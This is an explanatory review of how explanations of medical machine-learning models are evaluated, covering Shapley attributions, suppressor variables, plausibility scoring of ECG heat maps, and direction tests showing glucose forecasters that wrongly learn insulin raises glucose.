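For the invented patient's large meal, the correct attribution to insulin was −120 in model A and +60 in model B. Suppose a faulty explanation method swaps the two numbers:

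| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model (A) | −120: looks right | +60: looks wrong, so a developer may discard a good model |
| Flawed model (B) | +60: looks wrong and exposes the flaw | −120: looks right and hides the flaw |

A doctor who sees only the −120 can't tell whether it correctly describes model A or wrongly describes model B, and the +60 is just as ambiguous.

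When a model relies on the wrong inputs, a faithful explanation can look wrong to an expert, and this is useful because it helps reveal the problem. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical imaging classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlighted this information would agree poorly with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, but it would correctly show what the classifier was doing.

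The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a harder case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly to help decide who could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules, trained on the same records, predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The researchers could not check whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later found the pattern again with an additive model, in which a doctor could see the term for asthma and remove it.

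A faithful attribution for the neural network would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, which most doctors would have found implausible. If the developers had chosen an explanation method by asking doctors which output looked most sensible, they might well have picked one that hid the effect of asthma without making the model any less dangerous.

This model may not belong in the "flawed" row. Patients with asthma do have a lower risk of dying under the hospitals' existing care, and testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would confirm this. The forecast becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide who can go home, because patients with asthma would then miss the treatment that kept their risk low. Whether the explanation is plausible also depends on who reads it, since a doctor who knew about the hospitals' admissions policy might find it reasonable.

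### True to the model or true to the data

The asthma rule matched both the model and the patient records. An explanation can therefore be compared with the associations in the data, as well as with the model's computation and medical expectations.

The two versions of the Shapley value measure different things. For the large meal, the version that resets missing inputs gave the three models different attributions, while the version that accounts for correlations gave +30 to each input in all three. Those equal attributions describe the records fairly, because large meals and large doses always came together and glucose rose afterwards. But they give the false impression that insulin raises the glucose forecast in model A.

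Chen and colleagues, who framed the choice as being true to the model or true to the data, tested both versions on a linear model trained to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version that resets inputs gave body mass index no credit, which is correct if the goal is to show what the model uses. The version that respects correlations did give it credit, because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs. This second result could be useful to someone checking for discrimination, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded.

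Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on tasks with a measurable goal. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. The forecast risk of default fell much further with the resetting version's rankings, because the other version sometimes ranked inputs highly that the model barely used. They also used gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that keeps only a few genes from each correlated group, and checked which version ranked more of the 40 highly. The correlation-respecting version did better on this task because it also assigned importance to related genes that the model had dropped.

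A different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, gave much the same result with the resetting version. It took seconds to fit, while the correlation-respecting calculation took six hours. So a researcher interested in the data may do better to change the model than the explanation method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy. Being true to the data also has a limit in medicine, because a method that perfectly reported the associations in the pneumonia records would still present asthma as protective.

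### Inputs that help without being related to the outcome

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that researchers can't measure whether explanations are correct until they define "correct". They object that many methods define importance as whatever their own algorithm computes, which leaves no independent standard to check the result against. As a minimum requirement for most medical purposes, they propose the statistical association property, which means that a method gives importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome.

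Popular methods violate this requirement even on very simple data. They do so because of suppressor variables, inputs that carry no information about the outcome on their own but help the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. Haufe and colleagues use the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to adjust blood pressure readings for age.

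Some invented numbers show what happens to the attributions. Let normal blood pressure be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the risk of disease depend only on how far a reading exceeds this. The ideal model computes

$$\text{score}=\text{blood pressure}-100-0.5\times\text{age}$$

The reference is the average patient, aged 60 with a blood pressure of 130, who scores 0. An 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 also scores 0, because 140 is normal at that age. The resetting version of the Shapley value gives +10 to blood pressure and −10 to age. A doctor could easily conclude from this that old age protects against the disease, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

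Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two inputs. Let $z$ be the signal that determines the outcome and $\eta$ a disturbance unrelated to it:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=z$$

A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than guess, yet subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ gives a perfect forecast. Wilming and colleagues analysed common explanation methods on data of this type and found that most assign importance to $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods as having this fault, although for Shapley values it can depend on how the method fills in missing inputs.

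Accounting for correlations between inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose normal pressures and excesses over normal vary equally among patients, and both follow a bell curve. A reading 10 above average, with no age given, then suggests an excess of 5. If blood pressure comes first, it gets +5 and age gets −5 for cancelling it. If age comes first, neither input changes the forecast. The averages are +2.5 for blood pressure and −2.5 for age. Even the version that is supposed to be true to the data therefore gives a nonzero score to age, which has no relation to the disease.

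One method that does pass the test, called Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output across patients. In the example, the score is unrelated to age because the age term only cancels the effect of age on blood pressure, so Pattern gives age zero. That is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know whether older patients are at higher risk. But it would mislead a developer deciding whether to stop collecting patients' ages. The forecasts would get worse without them, so −10 is more useful to the developer.

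Even so, −10 correctly describes what the model computes, and the error is in reading it as a statement about disease.

Haufe and colleagues' broader point holds despite this objection, since an attribution method rarely comes with a statement of which question its scores can be used to answer. They describe a regulator who wants to know whether a model treats a protected group unfairly, a doctor who worries that the model relies on medically irrelevant inputs, and a developer who wants to remove inputs the model doesn't use. They say no current method serves all three.

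The statistical association property is also only a minimum requirement. Asthma satisfies it because it was associated with survival. No one knows how much suppressor variables distort explanations of real medical models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem across many methods in simulations, but says the practical effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. Even so, the blood pressure example adds a case missing from the two-by-two table, in which a sound model's true explanation looks wrong.

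### The case against scoring plausibility

Plausibility is nonetheless a common way to score explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that measured explanation quality with numbers, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion. These 68 usually compared the inputs or image regions that a method highlighted with those that a person had marked.

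Jin and colleagues point out that a plausibility score depends on both the model and the explanation method. When researchers compare models using the same method, a higher score may mean that one model has learned more sensible features. Direction tests on glucose models check this without using attributions. When researchers compare methods on the same model, the model's mistakes stay the same, so a method that scores higher will tend to make wrong forecasts look convincing as well as right ones. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation.

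They also prove that plausible explanations can't help a doctor and a model to outperform both working alone if wrong predictions get explanations as plausible as right ones. The reason is easy to see in a simple case. Suppose the model is right with probability $a$, the doctor is right with probability $h$, and the doctor accepts the model's answer with probability $p$, regardless of whether it is correct. Then

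$$\text{team accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,h$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of $a$ and $h$. If the model is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and the doctor accepts 70% of the model's answers, the team is right 83.5% of the time. If the doctor instead accepts 90% of the model's correct answers and only 40% of its wrong ones, and is still right 80% of the time on the rest, the team is right 90.5% of the time.

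The evidence on whether plausibility goes with correctness is mixed. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations for correct and incorrect predictions. On a brain tumour grading task, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. Correlations of that size might help a doctor a little, but many explanations would still be misleading.

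They also argue, less convincingly, that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility carries no information about its faithfulness, because plausibility is judged against human expectations and faithfulness against the model. This holds only if human expectations and the model are unrelated, but doctors and models both learn from patients with the same diseases. If there is independent reason to think that an accurate model relies on the same signs as doctors do, a plausible explanation of it is more likely to be faithful.

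### Scoring ECG explanations against guidelines

Supporters of plausibility mostly stress that people must be able to use an explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation, and *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that clinicians can catch a model's errors by judging how plausible its explanations are. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues study electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in *Beyond Local Inspection* (July 2026). They score explanations against diagnostic guidelines and deliberately leave faithfulness out.

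Guidelines for reading ECGs are unusually precise about where to look. Each heartbeat appears as a small bump, then a tall spike called the QRS complex, a nearly flat stretch called the ST segment and a broader bump. Doctors examine the interval before the spike for signs of atrioventricular block, a delay in the signal between the heart's chambers; the ST segment for signs of ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle; and the shape of the spike for signs of right and left bundle branch block.

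Gumpfer and colleagues trained one neural network for each of these four conditions on a public dataset and applied 13 explanation methods to it. They used only cases where the network had correctly detected the condition. Instead of inspecting single heartbeats, they added up the attributions over many and measured what share fell in the region that the guidelines specify, with cardiologists checking the regions. Because the regions differ in size, they rescaled this share so that random attributions score 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. A negative score is worse than chance. These are the scores of five of the methods:

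| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient × input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the inputs by passing it backwards through the layers. SIGN is a modification that uses only whether an input is positive or negative. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks.

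Plain LRP was excellent on the bundle branch blocks, but for ischaemia it put only 4.6% of its attribution on the ST segment, compared with 38.1% for random attributions and 63.8% for LRP with SIGN. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. Many of them mainly followed the height of the ECG trace. For integrated gradients, the average correlation between attribution and height was 0.69. Such a method does well when the diagnosis depends on a tall spike but fails when it depends on a nearly flat segment. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank methods by their worst condition instead of their average.

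The paper gives two reasons for leaving faithfulness out. First, the networks were accurate, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99, and earlier work had suggested that similar networks concentrate on the electrodes that guidelines recommend, so the paper treats the networks as stand-ins for the medical pattern. Second, it argues that the comparison is fair whatever the networks do, because every method explains the same network, and explanations that put 4.6% and 63.8% on the ST segment can't both be right about one network.

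The different percentages show that the choice of method matters, but not which method describes the network better. Two methods can produce different attributions for the same model because they use different reference values. Suppose a network gives equal weight to the height of the spike and the height of the ST segment. If the reference is a flat line, a normal spike of 1.5 millivolts gets fifteen times as much credit as the 0.1-millivolt ST shift that indicates ischaemia. If the reference is a normal heartbeat, the shift gets all the credit because the spike matches the reference. Both attributions are faithful to the network, but only the second would help a cardiologist.

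Gumpfer and colleagues keep the model fixed and choose between methods by plausibility, a practice that Jin and colleagues reject. Since the study covers only correct detections, it can't show whether LRP with SIGN also highlights the ST segment when a network falsely detects ischaemia. Gumpfer and colleagues accept that a method could score well by highlighting regions the network doesn't use, and they describe their test as a complement to tests of faithfulness. The test seems a sensible way to rule out methods that systematically miss small signals, provided there is good reason to believe that the model uses those signals. That condition would fail for the pneumonia model, whose faithful explanation would score poorly against a guideline that listed asthma as a danger sign.

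### A four-part assessment

Lago and colleagues try to combine the criteria in one procedure, which they circulated as a preprint in June 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their article is a research proposal and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy.

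The procedure assesses an explanation method on four criteria, in this order:

- Consistency: similar inputs should get similar explanations.
- Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts have marked as relevant.
- Fidelity, another word for faithfulness: the explanation should match the model's internal workings. Suggested tests include deleting inputs and scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes.
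- Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do a task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. They compared two heat-map methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and did better on fidelity. The heat maps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, though the model's accuracy remained stable. The framework sets no pass marks, because Lago and colleagues think these should depend on the task.

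The order is meant to save clinicians' time because a method should pass the first three criteria before anyone runs a study with medical experts. This is a good reason to put usefulness last, but not to put plausibility before fidelity, since researchers can test both of those on existing data. Lago and colleagues say that the two need independent evaluation, and their classifier that uses background patient information shows why. A faithful heat map of that classifier would fail the plausibility test and might never reach the fidelity test. If fidelity came first, the heat map would pass, and its implausibility would then count as evidence against the classifier.

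## Agreement with known physiology

Cardiologists can use ECG guidelines to decide where on the trace to look. Physiology sometimes allows a stricter test, because we know what should happen when one input changes. For example, extra insulin lowers blood glucose and extra carbohydrate raises it. If a glucose model forecasts the opposite, or an explanation attributes a rise to insulin, the model or the explanation is wrong.

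Checks against known physiology have exposed serious faults in glucose models that looked accurate. They are much less useful for showing that an explanation is correct, because a model can pass for several reasons that have little to do with how good its explanation is.

### Direction, size, timing and order

Researchers check four properties of a model's response: direction (whether the forecast goes up or down), size (how far it moves), timing (when the effect starts, peaks and fades), and order (whether the model ranks several doses or treatments correctly). Checking size requires detailed knowledge of the patient, but checking order often doesn't. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, give the example of a small salad and a whole birthday cake. Researchers may not know exactly how much either would raise a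 person's glucose, but the cake would certainly raise it more.

A researcher can check direction by running a direction test or by looking at the attributions. Attributions take some care because they are relative to a reference value. For a linear model, Prendin and colleagues show that the Shapley value of insulin is

$$\phi_{\text{insulin}}=\beta\,(i-\bar i)$$

where $\beta$ is the change in the forecast per unit of insulin, $i$ is the dose and $\bar i$ is the average dose. Suppose $\beta$ is −20 mg/dL and the average dose is 2 units. Someone who takes no insulin then gets an attribution of +40 for insulin, even though insulin lowers the forecast in this model. The thing to check is whether the attribution falls as the dose rises.

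A direction test examines only the model, whereas attributions also depend on the attribution method.

Glucose is the best variable for these checks because the effects of insulin and carbohydrate on it are well established, sensors measure it every five minutes, and good simulators exist. The best known is the UVA/Padova simulator, a system of equations with more than 30 internal quantities. The FDA accepts it as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms that control insulin pumps. It can simulate the same lunch on the same day with and without an insulin dose.

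Few inputs in intensive care have a clear expected effect on the forecast. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, but it isn't obvious whether a higher dose should raise or lower the predicted risk of death, because the sickest patients need the highest doses.

### How insulin comes to look as if it raises glucose

Most large insulin doses accompany a meal, and their size is roughly proportional to the carbohydrate in it. Carbohydrate raises glucose sooner than injected insulin lowers it, so the records of a typical meal show a dose followed by a period of rising glucose. A model can easily learn this combined effect instead of the separate effects of carbohydrate and insulin.

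Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, found that a neural network treated insulin as raising glucose within five minutes, which is too soon for insulin to have any real effect. The network was trained on data from 18 people who used automated insulin systems at home. In these data, insulin and carbohydrate had a correlation of 0.32.

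Missing records make the confusion worse. If a patient logs the insulin but not the meal, the whole rise in glucose seems to follow from the insulin. Prendin and colleagues used a dataset in which one person logged 31 meals over a period when the researchers would have expected at least 141.

Automated pumps are another source of confusion because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Suppose glucose is 160 mg/dL and climbing, so the pump gives an extra half unit. Half an hour later glucose is 185, which is 2 lower than it would have been without the extra insulin. But the record shows only that glucose rose by 25 after the extra insulin was given.

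Namazi and Shakeri measured the size of this distortion in the UVA/Padova simulator. They distinguished background insulin, which a pump delivers continuously, from single doses. In ordinary simulated records, more insulin of either kind went with higher glucose later. When they changed only the insulin, more insulin went with lower glucose.

| | Correlation in ordinary records | Correlation when only insulin changes | Slope in ordinary records (mg/dL per unit) | Slope when only insulin changes (mg/dL per unit) |
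|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background insulin | +0.45 | −0.93 | +65.5 | −11.5 |
| Single doses | +0.46 | −0.90 | +7.5 | −3.3 |

A model that also receives past glucose readings could separate the pump's reaction from the insulin's effect, but training does little to encourage this. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (Shakeri, 2025) reviewed how much glucose models gain from data on insulin, meals and activity. Adding these inputs typically reduced error by 5 to 10% for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and by 10 to 20% at 60 minutes. In one of the reviewed studies, removing all of them made the forecasts slightly better.

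A model can get the direction of insulin's effect wrong with little loss of accuracy because recent glucose already predicts the next half hour well, people often record meals 15 to 30 minutes early or late, and their carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20 to 40%.

### Two networks with nearly the same error

Prendin and colleagues designed a case study to show how such a fault could affect treatment. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of one woman's glucose, insulin and meal records, then tested them on ten later days. The networks had the same structure except that one had a fixed filter at its input. The filter converted each dose and meal into an estimate of how much insulin and carbohydrate was still active in the body. This gave the network better information about timing but didn't force it to learn the right direction of each input's effect on glucose.

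The network without the filter was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 21.43 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.16 mg/dL at 60 minutes, compared with 21.67 and 33.45 mg/dL for the network with the filter. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the network without the filter or regarded the two as equal.

The SHAP attributions differed clearly between the two networks. In the network without the filter, insulin tended to raise the forecast at both 30 and 60 minutes, while carbohydrate had a mixed effect at 30 minutes and correctly raised it at 60. In the network with the filter, insulin mainly lowered the forecast and carbohydrate mainly raised it.

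Prendin and colleagues then used each network to recommend extra insulin after meals. If glucose was above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, a simple program tried several doses and chose the one with the lowest value of

$$J(i)=(\hat g(i)-120)^2+10\,i^2$$

where $i$ is the dose and $\hat g(i)$ is the forecast if the patient takes it. The first term penalises forecasts far from 120 mg/dL, and the second discourages large doses. A physiological simulation, fitted to the patient's own records, estimated what would have happened if she had followed the advice.

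With the filtered network's 30-minute forecasts, the median share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 60.9% to 80.7%, and the median share below 70 mg/dL was 0%. The other network never recommended insulin, so using it did not change glucose levels.

That second result follows almost entirely from the reversed direction. If the forecast is above 120 and every extra unit raises it further, a dose of zero always has the lowest $J$. The dosing experiment therefore shows what the fault does, but adds little independent evidence that SHAP described the networks correctly. SHAP also wasn't needed to find the fault, because the dosing program effectively tests the direction each time it compares several doses.

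The evidence is also limited to five periods after meals in one patient, who was chosen from a dataset of 12 because her records were unusually complete. But the main lesson, that two models can have nearly identical errors even when only one is useful for choosing a dose, probably holds more widely.

Emerson and colleagues found similar faults in a larger dataset totalling 19 years of records. They used SHAP to trace how insulin and carbohydrate affected forecasts over the four hours after a dose or meal. Overall, insulin slightly raised the forecast, and carbohydrate lowered it at around 50 and 95 minutes.

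The timing was partly right despite these errors. Insulin lowered the forecast most after 45 to 55 minutes, close to the 55 minutes in a standard physiological model. Carbohydrate raised it most after 10 to 25 minutes, compared with 40 minutes in the physiological model. Someone who checked only when insulin lowered the forecast most might have concluded that the network modelled insulin quite well.

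Emerson and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the data. First, they removed days with unusually high or low carbohydrate intake, partly because a low total could mean that someone had failed to log a meal. In the model, insulin then changed glucose in the right direction at one, two, three and four hours, but carbohydrate changed it in the wrong direction at three and four. Second, they added meals they suspected people had not logged. This corrected the direction for carbohydrate at all four times, but insulin still raised glucose in the model at four hours.

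The second repair is harder to interpret because the same physiological model was used to find the missing meals and to judge the result. Some improvement was therefore likely even if a few of the added meals never happened.

### Paired simulations

Namazi and Shakeri tested the models directly, without any attributions. They trained seven forecasters on simulated patients and tested them on 80 episodes from 20 others. For each four-hour episode, they ran the simulator with the original insulin plan and again with a changed one, keeping the patient, the history and the future meals the same. The true and predicted effects of the change are

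$$\Delta^{\text{true}}=g^{\text{changed}}-g^{\text{original}},\qquad \Delta^{\text{pred}}=\hat g^{\text{changed}}-\hat g^{\text{original}}$$

where $g$ is the simulated glucose and $\hat g$ is the forecast. Sign agreement is the percentage of cases in which the two effects have the same direction. The changed plans either multiplied background insulin by a number between 0 and 4 or added a single dose of up to three times the patient's average.

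| Forecaster | Background insulin, after 4 hours | Single dose, after 30 minutes | Single dose, after 2 hours | Single dose, after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 85.7% |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 7.6% | 45.6% | 76.4% |
| GRU | 9.5% | 12.2% | 33.7% | 76.2% |
| Glimmer* | 5.6% | 7.7% | 42.5% | 73.4% |
| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 26.3% | 33.1% | 61.7% |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 7.4% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
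| DLinear | no response | no response | no response | no response |

ARIMAX and DLinear are simple linear models, and the others are neural networks. Glimmer* is PatchMLP trained with a different measure of error. For background insulin, six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. They did much better on single doses four hours after the dose, but were nearly always wrong at 30 minutes.

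Even the low figures at 30 minutes slightly overstate performance, because one of the 13 "added doses" was zero, for which the correct answer is no change. Any forecaster should get that right, and it accounts for about 7.7 percentage points. Three of the neural networks scored between 7.4% and 7.7%, so they apparently got almost none of the nonzero doses right.

DLinear handles each input separately, so its glucose forecast can't depend on insulin. Sign agreement is therefore meaningless for DLinear, but the model is a useful benchmark for the size of predicted effects. Because it always predicts no effect, its error equals the size of the true effect, which was 52.1 mg/dL four hours after a change in background insulin. The other six forecasters had errors between 86.7 and 141.3 mg/dL, so assuming that insulin does nothing would have been more accurate than using any of them.

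For single doses the benchmark was 37.0 mg/dL. Four forecasters beat it, with ARIMAX the best at 25.7, and two were slightly worse.

Namazi and Shakeri think confounding is a likely reason for the reversed effects, though they don't claim to have shown that it is the only one. The design of the experiment may have strengthened the confounding. The models received the future insulin plan as an input, and in the training data a simulated pump set that plan in response to changing glucose. High insulin delivery two hours ahead was therefore a good clue that glucose would be high by then. A model trained for accuracy should use that clue, but it becomes misleading once someone sets the plan instead of the pump.

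A model could predict the correct direction of insulin's effect at four hours and still choose doses poorly. Namazi and Shakeri let each model pick the plan with the lowest predicted risk, using a score that penalises both high and low glucose over the whole four hours. ARIMAX had the best sign agreement for single doses but chose the best dose in only 6.25% of the 80 episodes, and it recommended no extra insulin in 67 of them. This makes sense because it usually predicted that extra insulin would raise glucose for at least the first two hours, which the score includes.

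The best model at this task, Glimmer*, chose correctly in 31.25% of episodes. Adding the same dose every time would have been correct in 47.5% of episodes, if that dose had been chosen with hindsight.

Namazi and Shakeri point out that the scoring stops after four hours and ignores any insulin still active, so it may favour large doses that would cause low glucose later. The largest available dose scored best in 38 of the 80 episodes. But the models also chose poorly when the experiment limited the extra dose to twice the patient's average, so very large doses don't fully explain the problem.

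Zou and colleagues tested whether models trained on data from people with type 1 diabetes who exercised could rank treatments by the size of their effect. Each model had to pick which of three treatments would have the largest effect. Random guessing is wrong 67% of the time on this task, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Some of those models combined neural networks with physiological equations. One kept the equations' map of which quantities affect which others but let neural networks learn how. It predicted that eating nothing would lead to higher glucose than eating 50 or 100 g of carbohydrate. The map specified that carbohydrate affects glucose, but the network had to learn the direction of that effect from the data.

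Shakeri describes a similar result from Lee and colleagues in 2024, who used a forecaster to control insulin delivery. The forecaster had predicted glucose much more accurately than a rule-based controller, but it kept patients within the target range for much less time.

### Training a model to give the right response

If the records teach a model the wrong direction, its developers can supply the right one during training. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, did this with a simple physiological equation. Write $G$ for glucose, $I$ for active insulin and $C$ for active carbohydrate. The equation is

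$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-k_G\,(G-G_b)-S_I\,I+k_C\,C$$

Glucose drifts back towards a personal level $G_b$ at a speed set by $k_G$. Insulin lowers glucose with strength $S_I$, and carbohydrate raises it with strength $k_C$. Training constrains both strengths to be non-negative. A neural network makes the forecast, and training penalises it both for differing from the recorded glucose and for deviating from the equation.

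Zhang and colleagues tested the model on records from 25 people, using four direction tests. In one, they added a correction dose of insulin when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL. The median share of forecasts that moved down or stayed the same was 0.85. The same neural network trained without the equation scored 0.71, so the equation helped but wasn't responsible for most of the score. Among other kinds of neural network, a transformer scored 0.41, a GRU 0.11 and an LSTM 0.01. All the models nearly always passed a test with extra carbohydrate at low glucose.

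The other two tests raised the model's estimates of active insulin and active carbohydrate without adding a dose or meal. PMB-NN scored only 0.57 and 0.56. Two extra units of active insulin lowered its 60-minute forecast by a median of 0.36 mg/dL, whereas the model's own equation, with typical parameter values, implies a fall of about 6 to 7 mg/dL. A 2-unit correction dose lowered the forecast by 3.90 mg/dL.

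These sizes matter because an unchanged forecast counts as a pass. A model that ignored insulin would score 1.00 on both insulin tests and beat PMB-NN. The equation alone also scored 1.00 on all four tests, but its parameters guaranteed that result. It was significantly less accurate than PMB-NN in every setting tested. With background insulin data, for example, its median error at 30 minutes was 18.89 mg/dL, compared with 16.24 mg/dL for PMB-NN.

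Accuracy and physiology conflicted during training. Zhang and colleagues compared the changes to the network that would reduce the penalty for prediction error with those that would reduce the penalty for departing from the physiological equation. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite, the values were −0.90 with background insulin data and −0.83 without. The network had to move away from the equation to fit the recorded glucose better. Zhang and colleagues think the equation may be too simple or the records too confounded.

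Some of the four parameters that seem to explain the patient are hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation separately to 100 random selections of each person's days and called an estimate stable if its standard deviation was less than half its average. Every estimate of $G_b$ and $k_G$ was stable. Estimates of the strengths of insulin and carbohydrate were each stable in 72% of cases with background insulin data and 83% without.

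These results come from fitting the equation alone. Training it together with the network often gave different values. Depending on the parameter and dataset, only 28% to 62.5% of the jointly trained estimates fell within the range from the separate fits. The ranking of people by insulin strength was also only weakly consistent between two recording periods (correlation 0.38). A doctor could trust the direction of the insulin effect, which the developers built in, but not the exact number for a patient.

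Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, enforce both direction and size without a physiological equation. Their model builds a forecast in many small steps, and the training penalty acts on how each step responds to insulin and carbohydrate. Write $E$ for that response in mg/dL, and $\ell$ and $u$ for its lower and upper limits. The penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \ell-E)+\max(0,\ E-u)$$

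The limits are −60 and −30 for one unit of insulin, and 5 and 80 for 25 g of carbohydrate. Neither range includes zero, so the model is also penalized for ignoring an input.

Without the penalty, the model's direction score on simulated patients was 0.478, averaged over insulin and carbohydrate. It got both directions right at the same moment only 0.2% of the time. From these two figures, it seems that the model was nearly always right about one input and wrong about the other. With the penalty, the score rose to about 0.94, and the model got both directions right more than 91% of the time.

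The improvement came with a larger typical error two hours ahead, which rose from 18.3 mg/dL to between 23.4 and 24.9, although the error at 30 minutes barely changed. A different kind of neural network, trained with the ranking penalty that Zou and colleagues introduced, had a two-hour error of 13.1 and a direction score of 0.90. But it responded less strongly to carbohydrate and got both directions right less often, so the better choice depends on how much accuracy one would give up for more reliable responses.

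A model can score perfectly for direction and order without forecasting accurately. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues trained one comparison model only to rank treatments correctly, with no reward for accurate forecasts. It scored 1.000 on both measures, but its forecasts were typically off by about 62 mg/dL.

### Interpreting failures

Comparing an attribution with known physiology tests the model and the attribution method together, so a wrong sign doesn't show which of them is at fault. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, because their version of SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, and insulin and carbohydrate clearly aren't.

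A sound model can appear to conflict with known physiology because of the explanation method. In the invented patient's example, insulin lowers model A's forecast, but the version of the Shapley value that accounts for correlations gave insulin +30.

A direction test can usually show whether a positive attribution for insulin comes from the model or the attribution method. If adding insulin raises the forecast while everything else stays the same, the model is at fault. If it lowers the forecast, the positive attribution came from the method, or from using a method that measures something else. It therefore makes sense to run direction tests before looking at attributions. The test inputs include extra insulin without the usual food, which may be rare in the training data. This is still a fair test of a model that will recommend doses, because it will have to handle such inputs in use.

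An explanation that shows a reversed effect can also be an accurate description of a model that predicts well. In many records, extra insulin is a sign that glucose is about to rise, just as asthma was a sign of survival among the pneumonia patients. If people and pumps keep behaving as they did in the training data, a model that uses this sign may forecast better than one that doesn't.

Emerson and colleagues found that a neural network that had confused insulin and carbohydrate still had lower median errors than two physiologically constrained models in every situation they tested. Its advantage was largest when glucose was low. They suspect that the network had learned the effect of the snacks people eat to treat low glucose, which often go unlogged. Its forecasts would then be right in the usual case, when the person eats. But a low-glucose alarm has to work when the person hasn't noticed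 the problem and won't eat, and a forecast that includes the effect of a snack might be too high to trigger the alarm.

It isn't clear how much reversed insulin effects harm alarms in practice. Namazi and Shakeri tested forecasters on data from four clinical trials, with alarms set to give about two false warnings a day. The forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of the low-glucose episodes that began within half an hour of an insulin dose, compared with 67.6% of all other episodes. A method that just repeats the last glucose reading, without using insulin data, showed the same kind of gap in all four trials. The models' mistakes about insulin may therefore not be the cause, and low glucose soon after a dose may just be harder to predict.

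### Interpreting passes

The value of a pass depends on whether the model could have failed. Prendin and colleagues' filtered network could have learned that insulin raises glucose, so its correct response is evidence that it learned something from the data. The equation in PMB-NN could not have failed, so its perfect score is no evidence of learning. Interventional Flow Matching lies between these cases. Its training penalised wrong responses at each small step, and in the test its complete forecasts for new simulated patients usually changed in the right direction too. That is evidence that the training worked, but as Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the model discovered cause and effect.

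Studies also differ in how they score a model that doesn't respond. Zhang and colleagues count an unchanged forecast as a pass, Namazi and Shakeri report no sign agreement for a model that never responds, and Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues leave out cases with negligible responses. The same unresponsive model could therefore look perfect in one study and have no score in another. Many glucose models make little use of insulin, so it would be better to report "no response" as a separate result and always give the size of the effect.

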